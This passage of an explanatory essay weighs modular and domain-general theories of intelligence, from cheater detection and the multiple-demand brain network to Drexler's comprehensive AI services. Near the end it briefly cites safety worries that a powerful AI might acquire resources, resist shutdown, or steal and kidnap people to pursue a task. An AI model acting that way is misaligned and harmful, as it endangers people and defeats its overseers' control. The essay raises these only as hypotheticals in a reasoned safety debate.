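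The idea that everyday subjects simply make logic easier does not explain a result that Barrett and Kurzban describe. Volunteers were given the rule that people who have worked for 15 years receive a pension. Those who imagined being a worker looked for people who had worked long enough but had received no pension. Those who imagined being the employer looked for people who had a pension but had not worked long enough. Strictly speaking, the rule does not forbid such pensions, so the "employers" got the logic wrong, but they found the people who would be cheating them.

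A general reasoner who understood what each side cared about might make the same choices. The case for a module would be stronger if brain damage could remove the ability to detect cheats and little else. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients who have trouble reasoning about social exchange have other social difficulties too. The experiments make specialised social reasoning plausible, but they do not show that there is a module as narrow as a cheater detector.

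### What brain damage can separate

The evidence is firmer for perception. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise most objects, a condition called prosopagnosia. The reverse is extremely rare, but Morris Moscovitch and colleagues studied a man, C.K., who struggled to recognise objects after a head injury but still recognised faces normally. In Arcimboldo's portraits, which are made up of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but not the vegetables. This double dissociation makes it unlikely that faces are just harder to recognise than other objects. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adds that face recognition becomes narrower with experience. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

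Even Fodor accepted that perception is modular, so the dissociation doesn't help settle whether thought is modular too. Studies of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, come closer to settling that. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three people with aphasia so severe that they could not reliably use grammar to tell apart sentences like "the man chased the lion" and "the lion chased the man". They could still do subtraction, where order also matters, and sums with brackets. In a later review, Evelina Fedorenko and Varley reported that some people with almost no language left can solve logic problems and work out what someone else is thinking.

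Language and reasoning must therefore rest on at least partly different machinery. But arithmetic, logic and understanding other people might all share a component that the strokes spared, so aphasia is good evidence that language relies on specialised machinery but weak evidence that every other ability does too.

Carruthers also points to conditions that begin in childhood. Children with autism can have normal intelligence but find it hard to understand what others think, while children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are talkative and sociable but have severe difficulty with practical and spatial problems. However, autism often also affects the senses and the control of thought and action, which makes the contrast less clear.

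The brain does not seem to have one region for each job, since most sizeable regions of cortex take part in several kinds of task. Broca's area, which researchers once thought was devoted to producing speech, also helps people recognise actions and put them in order. Tasks may differ more in which regions work together than in which regions they use. This fits a mind of specialised parts only if the parts are smaller than abilities such as speech and can combine in many ways.

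### How specialists could think together

In *The Architecture of the Mind*, Carruthers accepts that defenders of massive modularity must explain how modules could produce thought as flexible as ours. His earlier work gives an example from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny, in which Max's accomplice says he withdrew money from their London bank today. Almost any fact might show that the accomplice is lying, such as that today is a public holiday or that someone saw him in New York. Currie and Sterelny concluded from this that no module could be responsible for understanding other people.

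Carruthers replies that a module could do its part without any information about banks. It needs only the principle that people who have not done something memorable today believe that they have not done it. It can then pass another system the single question of whether the accomplice withdrew the money. That system works out that he did not, because the banks were closed, and the module concludes from this that he is lying. Neither system has to search through everything Max knows.

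Harder problems require people to combine information from different modules, and Carruthers thinks that language does this. Suppose someone is trying to remember where an object is. One module represents the geometry of the room and places the object in a corner with a long wall to the left. Another represents the properties of things and places the object near a red wall. Both pass their results to the language system so that the person can talk about them, and grammar allows that system to join the two descriptions in one sentence.

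The person can say this sentence silently. The half of the language system that handles comprehension then processes the imagined sentence much as it would someone else's speech, and builds a mental model of the scene. Other modules can respond to the model, and their responses lead to new sentences, which restart the cycle. General thinking would then consist of repeated cycles of inner speech between specialised modules.

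Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested part of this idea. Adults who lose their bearings in a rectangular room with one coloured wall usually use both the room's shape and the colour to find a hidden object. When the volunteers had to repeat recorded speech at the same time, they tended to rely on shape alone, but they still tended to use both when clapping along to a rhythm. Language may therefore help people combine the two kinds of information, but it can't be essential, since later experiments found that fish and monkeys can combine them as well.

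The evidence from aphasia poses a problem for Carruthers. It supports the claim that language is a separate specialised system, but some people with severe aphasia still reason well, even though they probably cannot use inner speech to combine their thoughts. They may need only one module to solve a logic problem, or they may rely on visual images. Carruthers later gave a larger role to rehearsing actions in imagination, with inner speech as just one kind of rehearsal. This change fits the evidence from these patients better but makes the theory harder to test.

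Carruthers also concedes that people can suppose something new, such as that the object has moved, and that no module or set of modules could produce this supposition. He thinks small changes to the design might allow it. But the ability to come up with new possibilities and judge them is much of what people mean by general intelligence, so those small changes would matter a great deal.

In his account, some modules produce beliefs and others produce desires, perhaps including one that makes people want whatever raises their status in their society. If so, a machine could have the first kind without the second and understand a great deal without wanting anything. Whether it pursued lasting goals would depend on which modules its makers included.

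### Minsky's agents and Hanson's toolbox

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, hoped to explain how parts with no intelligence of their own could make up a mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he calls these parts agents, though most of them do very little. When a child builds a tower of blocks, no agent can build it alone. An agent called Builder switches on others that begin the tower, add blocks and stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place.

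Minsky uses the same approach to explain how children's reasoning improves. A young child who sees someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one usually says there is now more water. An older child says the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the older child has reorganised existing agents rather than gained a better general reasoner. The water's height suggests there is more, and its thinness suggests there is less. These judgements cancel out, leaving the decision to an agent that tracks whether anyone has added or removed water.

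This shows how a mind might settle a conflict without a central judge. Minsky describes many such arrangements, but says less about how a mind would find the right one for an unfamiliar problem.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests an answer based on single-celled organisms. The most adaptable ones make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. This uses extra resources, but it helps new chemical pathways evolve by trial and error, because many different sets of enzymes can do the same job. Hanson gives the example of electronic circuits with four inputs and four outputs. Four logic gates are enough to build any of the circuits he considers, but random changes produce new ones much more easily when there are sixteen gates.

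A human brain might likewise contain a very large number of modules that can combine in many ways. Evolution would search for useful combinations over many generations, individuals would search as they learn, and cultures would pass on what they found. Hanson thinks this explains why practised tasks activate less of the brain and why people sometimes manage well after losing large parts of it. It could also explain why human abilities began to grow so quickly without much change in the brain's structure. Our ancestors might have accumulated enough modules to copy one another reliably, which then let their abilities grow through culture.

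A brain with a core could show most of these patterns too, so they only modestly support the toolbox view. Hanson also says a toolbox needs a simple, general way to search through combinations. He expects most of the intelligence to be in the tools, but the search procedure would serve every kind of task. Damage to it could leave a person with old skills but unable to learn new ones.

### Compact or ensemble

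*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats the same disagreement as one about which problem-solving methods can exist. Under the compact hypothesis, a single method that is not composed of narrower ones can work efficiently on real-world problems. Under the ensemble hypothesis, any method not composed of narrower ones is either hopelessly slow or not truly general.

The essay favours an ensemble, partly because of "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every string of zeros and ones is equally likely, guessing that the last symbol will repeat is right exactly as often as guessing that it will change. But real problems are not an even mixture of all possible ones. The sun rises every morning, and a method that exploits such regularities can do well on a huge range of tasks. The essay accepts this objection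 but leaves open how much regularity there is.

If intelligence is compact, learning to predict better in one subject should improve prediction in many others. If it is an ensemble, a learner must master each subject more or less separately, which would slow AI progress, according to the essay. A commenter asked why an AI that could run many copies of itself would not learn all the subjects at once. The essay has no good answer, so AI progress might not slow much even if the ensemble hypothesis is correct.

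Another commenter proposed a better division, between agents that use one process for everything, agents with a fixed collection of specialised processes, and agents that build new specialised processes as they need them. The essay's author replied that "ensemble" had mostly meant the third kind, and also guesses that people have some general machinery for planning, abstraction and learning new tasks. If so, specialised processes carry out most tasks but something more general builds them, and the ensemble hypothesis no longer rules out a domain-general core.

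Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that human generality is an illusion, and that people feel general because they do not notice the many things they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary computer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

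Goldfeder and colleagues propose that developers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such an AI could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure its success by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect developers to achieve this through specialisation, because unrelated tasks compete for a system's resources and training on one can make it worse at another. For example, they doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could fold proteins as well as an AI that specialises in them.

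The argument about human limits is sound, but it counts only against the claim that people can do everything. People would still have a domain-general core if they needed the same component for every task they can do. A machine that could quickly learn any useful task is close to what many people mean by a general intelligence. The advantages of specialists on known tasks do not explain what recognises an unfamiliar task and starts training a specialist for it.

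### Fodor's routing objection

Fodor raised a similar problem for massive modularity in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). The philosopher Murray Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, illustrates it with an imagined mind that has only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for squares. Before either module can start, something must mark each incoming item as a triangle or a square. If a single mechanism does this, it handles both shapes, so it is less specialised than the modules it serves. If each shape has its own marking mechanism, something must send each item to the right one, which raises the same problem again.

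Cheater detection makes the difficulty more serious. The detector separates honest exchanges from dishonest ones, so something must first recognise that an exchange is taking place. When one person hands another a bag of apples, it might be a sale, a gift, a bribe or the return of lost property, and an observer may need to know about local customs or last week's quarrel to tell which. Whatever recognises exchanges has to handle all of these situations, so it is less specialised than the cheater detector. Fodor also doubts that any module could recognise exchanges reliably, because the clues are subtle and could come from anywhere.

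The objection shows that some parts of the mind must be broader than others, but a broad part need not be very intelligent. A hospital receptionist deals with every kind of patient without being able to treat any of them. Fodor must also claim that recognising a problem takes the same open-ended reasoning as solving it. This is plausible for the apples but much less so for triangles.

### What the replies concede

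The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett denies that modules need a router to send them information. In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, he compares modules to enzymes, which float among many chemicals and act only on those that fit them. Similarly, light and sound both reach the eyes and ears, but no device has to send the light to the eyes. Each module could take the information that fits it from a common pool and put its results back for others to use.

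This works well when the right inputs have a distinctive form. A social exchange has no fixed appearance, so some earlier process must describe handing over apples in a form that fits the cheater detector, and Fodor can ask how that process works. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) argues that the model avoids the endless chain only by accepting serious drawbacks, and that it cannot explain how modules would respond to the meaning of information as well as its form. Barrett's model also requires a common pool that very different modules can read. Every kind of thinking would depend on this pool, although the pool itself does no reasoning.

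Sperber suggests that modules run in parallel and compete for limited resources. For example, someone who sees a wet street usually infers that it has rained. If they remember that the council washes the street on the first of the month, and that today is the first, this information becomes prominent and they do not make the usual inference. No higher process has to decide which inference to make. Sperber also imagines lecturing in London and failing for most of an hour to recognise his Paris dentist in the second row. In Paris he would have recognised the dentist at once, so even a module with the right input may not run when the context gives it little priority.

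If mental processes compete for limited shared resources, they don't need a central decision-maker, but the rules for allocating those resources become very important. Sperber thinks the mind favours processes that are likely to produce large effects for little effort. This rule would apply to every subject, and if it worked well, it would do much of what Fodor expected central systems to do. Sperber also accepts that working memory, which keeps information active for other processes to use, may be domain-general. He admits that his proposal is still vague.

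A system could also learn where to send its inputs. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AI models that send each input to specialised subsets of their parameters. In a common design, a small router scores each group of parameters by multiplying the numbers that represent a piece of text by a table of learned weights. Only the groups with the highest scores process that text. Routing can evidently be much simpler than the work that follows it. But the router in these language models can be simple because it and the specialists receive input that has already been heavily processed by layers that handle text on every subject.

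Pinker answers that recognition happens in layers. In the 1940s, the psychologist Fritz Heider showed that people who watch simple shapes moving on a screen automatically see some of them as trying to help or hurt others. Simple cues like these could feed a system that works out people's goals, and its output could help a system for social exchange recognise that someone is offering a trade. No layer has to interpret the whole situation. Pinker grants that some of the early layers may be domain-general, supplying information about objects, bodies or actions to many reasoning systems. He doesn't see this as a threat to his view, because he thinks of the mind as a network of organs that feed one another, not a set of isolated parts.

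Clarke points out that Cosmides and Tooby never claimed that the mind consists only of modules, and that in 1996 they argued for a domain-general ability to learn from frequencies. Their view is therefore closer to Fodor's than their disputes with him suggest. Both views allow for some general machinery, but Fodor expects it to do the thinking, while Cosmides and Tooby expect specialised parts to do most of it.

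Evolution could also produce shared machinery without favouring general intelligence itself. Finding food, choosing a mate and keeping track of favours are different problems, but each may require a person to count or to communicate. A mechanism for counting, for example, would be useful to every module that needs to count, so natural selection could favour improvements to it because they help with several problems. The mechanism would perform one specialised operation that contributes to solving many kinds of problem. Brain imaging would show it active during many unrelated tasks, and damage to it would impair all of them, even though it could not solve any of them by itself.

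## The view that specialised parts need a shared control network

The neuroscientist John Duncan believes that most of the human brain consists of specialised parts for seeing, hearing, remembering, using language and so on. In his view, the multiple-demand (MD) network helps with many kinds of problem by selecting and combining the outputs of these parts for each step of a task. The network could not recognise a face or understand a sentence by itself, but without it the specialised parts could not together produce an organised attempt at a new problem.

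Duncan takes a middle position. He expects specialised parts to do much of the mind's processing, as Cosmides and Tooby do, but he also shares Ruthenis's expectation that one component helps solve any difficult new problem. Duncan identifies this component with a particular set of brain regions, which makes his claim much easier to test than Ruthenis's.

### How researchers found the network

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. Since the early days of brain imaging, researchers studying attention, memory and self-restraint have repeatedly found activity in similar frontal and parietal regions.

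These similarities could have been misleading. People's brains differ in shape, so averaging many of them can blur two neighbouring specialised regions into what looks like one general region. In *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013), Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher therefore looked for overlap within individual brains. Their study involved 40 people and seven tasks, including arithmetic, holding information in memory and suppressing a misleading response. Each task had a hard and an easy condition, and subtracting the activity in the easy condition from that in the hard one showed which regions responded to the extra difficulty. Much the same regions responded across the tasks, and they often lay right beside specialised ones.

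Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, drew a more precise map from scans of 449 people, using three comparisons between tasks. In the first, people watched a series of pictures and looked for any picture that matched the one two places earlier or, in the easy version, for one particular picture. In the second, they judged whether two pairs of patterned shapes differed in the same way, or made a simpler match. In the third, they listened to sums or short fables and answered questions about them.

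Assem and colleagues divided each half of every person's cortex into 180 areas, and counted an area as part of the network only if its activity increased significantly in all three comparisons. In each hemisphere, 27 areas met this criterion. Ten of them form the core, because their activity exceeded the network's average in at least two of the three comparisons. The other 17 make up a weaker surrounding zone. When people rested in the scanner, activity also rose and fell together more closely among the core areas than among the surrounding ones. Parts of the cerebellum and of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, also responded to the tasks.

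The map seems reliable. When Assem and colleagues repeated the analysis on two separate groups of 210 people, they found 24 of the 27 areas in one group and 25 in the other, with no additional areas in either. They also found that a region towards the back of the temporal lobe responded to spoken sums, which settled a doubt about whether it was simply processing what people saw. The region had often become active in earlier experiments, but most of those used pictures.

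### How activity shifts with the task

A map of what three tasks share leaves out whatever is particular to each. The arithmetic and story tasks also differ in more than difficulty. People who hear a story about an eagle that rescues a man, and then decide whether it was about revenge or reciprocity, are thinking about something fairly abstract. Yet the network was less active during the stories than during simple addition and subtraction, so it may contribute much less to some kinds of understanding than to others.

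Subtracting brain activity during an easy task from activity during a hard one can also hide regions that both tasks use. Assem and colleagues found that nine of the ten core areas were more active during the easy memory and reasoning tasks than while people looked at a cross. Some of that extra activity may come from seeing pictures and pressing buttons, but people probably use the network in simple tasks as well as difficult ones.

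The 27 areas also differ from one another. For example, some in the upper frontal lobe responded relatively strongly to the memory task, and some in the parietal lobe to the sums. These preferences were modest but very consistent. Each task's pattern of responses across the network correlated above 0.98 between the two groups of 210 people, while the patterns for different tasks correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

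In a later study, *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture* (2024), Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues gave 37 people three tasks: remembering pictures, switching between rules, and holding back a response at a signal. The tasks activated overlapping areas even within individual brains, but each shifted the activity toward a different network next to the core. Rule switching, for instance, shifted it toward a network involved in directing attention. The strongest activity often fell on the border between the core and the neighbouring network.

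The senses show a similar arrangement. In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2021) asked people to remember either pictures or sounds. Making the task harder increased activity in almost exactly the same places for both. Right beside this shared network, patches that responded more to pictures alternated with patches that responded more to sounds. Assem and colleagues suggest that specialised regions pass information into the adjacent core and receive it back. This would explain why the network is so spread out, since it would need to be close to many specialised regions. The scans show that the regions are adjacent, but not that information passes between them.

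### Mental programs

Duncan, in *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain*, proposes that people achieve goals by assembling a series of sub-tasks into what he calls a mental program. To send a present to a friend abroad, for example, you have to find a box, fill in a customs form and pay the postage. You need to know what the present cost while filling in the form, but afterwards the price is useless and might even distract you, because the next step depends on the parcel's weight. On Duncan's account, the MD network defines each step, brings together the facts it requires, and then reorganises itself for the next one. He compares this to early AI programs that solved problems by breaking a goal into smaller goals.

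Duncan's theory also predicts a specific kind of failure, in which people understand a rule but do not follow it at the right moment. Psychologists call this goal neglect. It can occur in patients with major damage to the frontal lobes, and sometimes in healthy people when a task has many parts. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that activity in the same frontal and parietal regions builds up as people receive new instructions, as we would expect if those regions help to assemble the program before it runs.

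Recordings from monkeys show in more detail how a brain might put a goal aside and return to it. Watanabe, Kadohisa and colleagues (2023), in *Cycles of goal silencing and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving*, trained two monkeys to search five places on a screen for the one or two that gave a reward, then return to them in three further rounds. Electrodes recorded 498 neurons in the frontal cortex and 569 in the parietal cortex during the task.

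The neurons' signal for the rewarded place faded after the monkey found it, returned when the monkey needed to recall the place, and then lasted until the monkey responded. When there were two rewarded places, the signals for them grew stronger and weaker in turn, and frontal neurons also carried information about past and future choices. The monkeys clearly remembered the places even while the signals were weak, so the brain still held the memory. It may have done so through temporary changes to the connections between neurons, or through activity too faint for the electrodes to detect.

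### Puzzles with their parts already separated

If the network's main job is to divide problems into steps, people who are bad at reasoning tests should do much better when someone else divides the problems for them. Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) tested this on adults with matrix puzzles in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, and O'Brien and colleagues later repeated the experiment with children.

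People can fail an ordinary puzzle for several reasons. They must find the features that matter, such as shape and colour, and work out how each one changes. They also have to remember one part of the answer while they work on another, and combine the parts to choose among the options. Duncan and colleagues removed most of these demands. Each puzzle had three features that followed simple rules. People drew the answer instead of choosing it from a list, so they could draw the right shape, stop thinking about it, and move on to colour. The only real difficulty left was realising that they could handle the features one at a time.

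The low scorers did far better once the layout separated the features, so they must have been able to do the individual steps. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017) also reports that scores on the simplified puzzles correlated strongly with a standard test of fluid intelligence. Limited memory and slow thinking are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. The low scorers seem to have had trouble finding the parts of the problem and attending to them separately.

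However, the separated layout also tells people how many features there are, so some of those who did worse without it may simply have overlooked one. Duncan could reply that finding the parts is much of the work of dividing a problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that children with lower fluid intelligence did not gain more from the separated puzzles than other children, which is harder for him to answer. Dividing problems clearly helps children, but it may not explain why some reason better than others.

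The experiment did not measure anyone's brain, so its connection to the MD network depends on other evidence. But it suggests that a core could be important without containing much knowledge or doing any difficult calculation. It also shows that a teacher or a well-designed form can divide a problem for someone, as the network is supposed to do, at least when the teacher has already understood the problem.

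### Four rules when only one applies

Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested the same idea while scanning people's brains. Before each run, 36 adults memorised either two or four rules, each linking a geometric figure to a picture. For example, a triangle might mean pressing a key whenever a certain animal appeared. One figure was then shown, and only its rule applied to the pictures that followed at one per second for about half a minute. Some of these pictures were lures that belonged to another rule, and people had to ignore them.

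People used each of the two extra rules only once per run, for 15 seconds, and the analysis left those periods out. In the periods analysed, a person who had learned four rules was therefore doing exactly the same thing as a person who had learned two. Everyone could recite the rules perfectly before and after each run.

Tschentscher and colleagues divided the participants into two groups, with average IQs of 95 and 122. The lower-scoring group missed more targets when there were four rules, and their MD regions responded less to both targets and lures. The number of rules had no such effect on the brain's response to other pictures, so this group was not just paying less attention in general.

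This fits Duncan's theory well, because the added rules made it harder to keep the right one in focus without adding work to the current step. But the effect was small, with error rates between 1% and 4%. Each person saw 80 targets in each condition, so a 4% rate means missing about three.

Researchers identify MD regions by looking for *more* activity when a task gets harder, but here the added rules led to less, which also needs explaining. If activity had increased, someone could have attributed the increase to low scorers making more effort. Tschentscher and colleagues predicted the decrease in advance, which makes their explanation more convincing, but a weak response could still result from poor focus without causing it. *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence* reports a similar experiment with electrical recordings from the scalp. People with higher fluid intelligence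 showed stronger parietal signals from about a fifth of a second into processing, and stronger frontal signals slightly later. The difference therefore begins before most people would have had time to reflect on what they had seen.

### What the network encodes

A brain area can be equally active in two tasks and still carry different information in each. Researchers therefore compare the fine pattern of activity within each area. If the pattern reliably differs between viewing faces and viewing buildings, for example, the area carries some information about which one a person is looking at.

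Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024), in *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, examined what information each area of the cortex carried in scans of people who were remembering pictures, switching rules or holding back responses. Every area carried some information about both the task and the type of picture. Multiple-demand (MD) regions distinguished the tasks especially well. Responses to faces and buildings differed most in the visual cortex and in frontal and parietal areas just outside the MD core. This suggests that the core mainly represents the task a person is doing, while neighbouring areas represent more about the objects involved.

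Duncan's theory also requires the network to combine the two, so that each fact has the right role in the current step. Single neurons in monkeys often respond to combinations, such as a particular object at a particular place in a list. Shashidhara and colleagues used fMRI in people and found little sign of this. The effects of the task and the picture mostly added together. fMRI averages activity across huge numbers of neurons, so it could easily miss such combinations, but for now the best evidence for them comes from monkeys.

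The network does carry more detailed information when a task requires it. In *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026) asked people to press one of four buttons according to where a shape appeared and which of two memorised rules applied. People could easily see whether the shape was on the left or the right, but found it harder to tell whether it was nearer to or further from the centre. Visual areas carried more information about the easy distinction, while MD regions tended to carry more about the hard one. Most MD regions also distinguished the two rules.

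Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also recount earlier experiments that connect this information to behaviour. When people gave a wrong answer, for example, activity in the network represented the wrong information. Other researchers stimulated a frontal part of the network with magnetic pulses during scanning, and concluded that this part helps strengthen relevant information elsewhere in the network. The stimulation study is better evidence of control than activity alone, because the researchers changed the brain and observed the result.

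### Humans and macaques in a maze

If macaque monkeys have a similar network, it must have existed in some form long before humans did. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (Mione, Prins and colleagues, November 2026) is the first direct comparison. Humans and two macaques moved through a maze on a screen by looking from one junction to the next. They first saw the goal, then had to remember it while choosing between two open paths at each step. In a control task, there was no goal and only one path was open at a time, so they just followed the route.

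In humans, having to choose a route to the goal activated all the core MD areas. It also activated many areas outside the core, especially those that direct attention and gaze, as we might expect when people solve a maze with their eyes.

The macaques' combined results looked similar to the humans' in several places, including the middle of the frontal lobe, the insula (a fold deep in the side of the brain) and a small region towards the back of the temporal lobe. But humans had several separate patches of activity on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, while macaques had only one large patch. Unlike humans, macaques also showed activity in areas involved in touch and movement.

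The two animals also differed from each other. Only one showed activity in the parietal lobe, a major part of the human network. Even with a very lenient threshold, Mione and colleagues found no parietal activity shared by both animals. The parietal activity in the combined map therefore comes from a single monkey. With two animals, nobody can tell whether the other monkey's brain is organised differently, whether it approached the maze differently, or whether its signals were just weaker.

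The macaques also did only one task, while the human network is defined by its response to many. Earlier studies of macaques found activity in some of the same regions when the animals switched between tasks or looked away from a target, so these regions probably serve more than one purpose. If macaques have such a network, it is not enough for human-level intelligence. Either the human version works differently, perhaps because of its separate frontal patches, or humans owe much of their advantage to something else, such as language and culture.

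### Whether a spread-out network is a core

A domain-general core has to be a single component. The patches that make up the MD network are scattered over three lobes of the brain, but they could still work as one component if they were well connected. The core MD areas do seem to be closely connected, and they become active together in very different tasks.

The differences between the areas are a greater problem. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues found that information about the task followed different time courses in different parts of the network. It changed quickly in the frontal and parietal parts as people moved from seeing the shape to choosing a button. It changed less in the insula and a region in the middle of the frontal lobe, which may mean that these areas hold information about the overall task while the other parts process the current step. These timings are tentative because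 the fMRI scans and the more precise timing measurements came from different people, but they suggest that the network contains at least two subnetworks.

Assem and colleagues describe a review of two decades of brain-damage studies, which concluded that there is "no central executive". The review attributed different kinds of control, such as monitoring and setting up a task, to different parts of the frontal lobes. If that is right, the core might be a set of specialised control processes that are all needed whenever a task is difficult. Brain imaging would look much the same whether the core was one system or several.

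The tasks in these imaging experiments mostly involve following explicit rules for a few seconds or minutes at a time. They don't include comforting a friend, choosing a career or deciding that a problem is worth working on. The evidence strongly supports a shared network for many kinds of demanding tasks, but it doesn't show that people need this network for every kind of problem. To show that they need it, researchers have to study people in whom it is damaged.

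### Agent or workspace

Duncan's theory gives the network a large role in pursuing goals, so it might seem like an agent inside the brain that favours some outcomes over others. It could also be more like a workspace, which takes whatever goal it receives from elsewhere and combines it with the information needed to achieve it.

In all these experiments, the researchers set the goal. People looked for matching pictures because someone had asked them to, and the monkeys worked for rewards. MD regions carry information about goals and rewards, but a region can represent a goal without being its source.

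Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard (2025), in *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, came closer to studying self-directed behaviour. They gave 26 people a puzzle in which they moved coloured balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. In one condition, people planned their own moves. In the other, they could not see the target, and a red rectangle showed them which ball to move and where to put it. When people planned for themselves, they paused before the first move, especially if the puzzle needed four moves rather than two. Planning also increased activity in frontal and parietal regions, including the pre-supplementary motor area, in the middle of the frontal lobe. Researchers have long associated this area with voluntary action, and it also belongs to the MD network.

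The participants chose their own steps but not the target, and they earned half a penny for each puzzle they solved in the fewest moves. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how people find a path to a goal, but little about where goals come from. The two conditions also differ in several ways, because the people who followed instructions had no target in view, nothing to plan and no choices to make.

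On present evidence, "workspace" is the better description of the network. It fits Byrnes's theory, in which motivation ultimately comes from innate drives in the brainstem and hypothalamus. It also partly supports Ruthenis's view that general reasoning needs an objective each time it runs, because a mental program has to be for something. But Duncan's theory doesn't require the network to keep the same objective from one day to the next.

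A shared control network can still matter a great deal for coherent agency, even if a person's goals come from somewhere else. In goal neglect, people know what they are supposed to achieve but fail to act on it. If the network keeps behaviour directed at a goal over many steps, damage to it might leave someone's wishes intact but make their actions disorganised.

### A proposal for artificial systems

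In *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), including Duncan, proposed that AI developers borrow from this arrangement. They describe the MD system as a central processing unit that receives information from specialised parts, turns it into an abstract summary, and sends the results back to guide them. This description goes beyond the imaging evidence, but the proposal depends more on how the network is connected than on exactly what it computes.

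It recommends three features. The first is long-range loops, so that conclusions reached in one part of a system can change processing elsewhere. For example, a system that worked out from a conversation that it was looking at a kitchen could use this to interpret a blurred object in a picture. The second is a careful choice of which parts communicate most easily. Connecting every part to every other would take a lot of resources, so a few well-connected hubs should link many specialists. The third is the ability to change some connections quickly during a task, so the same units can take on different roles at each step.

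Some evidence already supported the second feature. One AI model that handled both text and images did better on several tests after its designers added layers that gradually merged the two. In small networks, rewarding efficient communication during training produced several brain-like properties. Achterberg and colleagues would rather make such structures slightly easier for a network to learn than have engineers copy the brain's anatomy. Whether the network used them would then depend on training.

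Achterberg and colleagues had less evidence for the other two features. In early 2023, language models could already pick up a new task from a few examples in their input without changing any connections, and Achterberg and colleagues accepted that larger models would probably get better at this. But they suspected that fully flexible thought might require connections that change during use. Language models have improved enormously since then, which has weakened that suspicion. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back also has a kind of long-range loop, though it runs through text.

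A machine with these three features could select information, divide up a task and keep track of its current step, but its goal would still have to come from its designers, its users or its training.

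## The view that AI services can be general without being an agent

Duncan and his colleagues asked how to build one machine that could work on problems of every kind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler doubts that general ability has to belong to one machine. He proposes that a growing collection of AI services could do anything people want done, and calls this "comprehensive AI services". He wrote the report largely in response to AI safety researchers who expected advanced AI to be a single powerful agent.

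### What a service is

A service uses limited resources and time to perform a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translator might do better if it knew a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still end at the end of the text. Any effort it spent on other things would make it slower or more expensive, so developers who want cheap, accurate translations would tend to eliminate that effort. Similarly, engineers who make a car as fast as possible end up with one that can't carry a busload of passengers.

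AI safety researchers often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, usually to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Drexler points out that the same claim also allows for a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to finish one small task. Such a machine would gain little by acquiring money or resisting shutdown.

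A fixed set of services would not be general, because people would eventually need something new. Drexler therefore includes a service that develops new services. People learn and act with the same brain, but AI developers can separate learning from acting. A car company can collect driving records from thousands of cars, train better software at a central site, test it and send it out, while the cars learn nothing on the road. Drexler thinks AI could speed up AI research in the same way, since that research also consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips and searching for better network designs. In his model, services can produce agents, but AI progress doesn't depend on them.

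Something still has to send each task to the right service, which is the problem Fodor raised for modules. Drexler suggests that a system could learn to represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, and choose the service whose list is most similar to the task's. A common measure of similarity between two lists q and k is

(q · k) / (|q| |k|),

which is close to 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If a request to translate a contract is (0.9, 0.1), it scores 0.99 with a translation service at (1, 0) and 0.11 with a chess service at (0, 1). Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and online shops already match customers to products in this way on a huge scale. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower service that trains a new one. As with the routers inside language models, this works only if an earlier step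 has described the task well.

### Designing a drug

Soares imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and worried that it might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replies that it wouldn't be sensible to treat cancer research as one task, because it includes modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals, allocating funding and treating patients, which require different skills.

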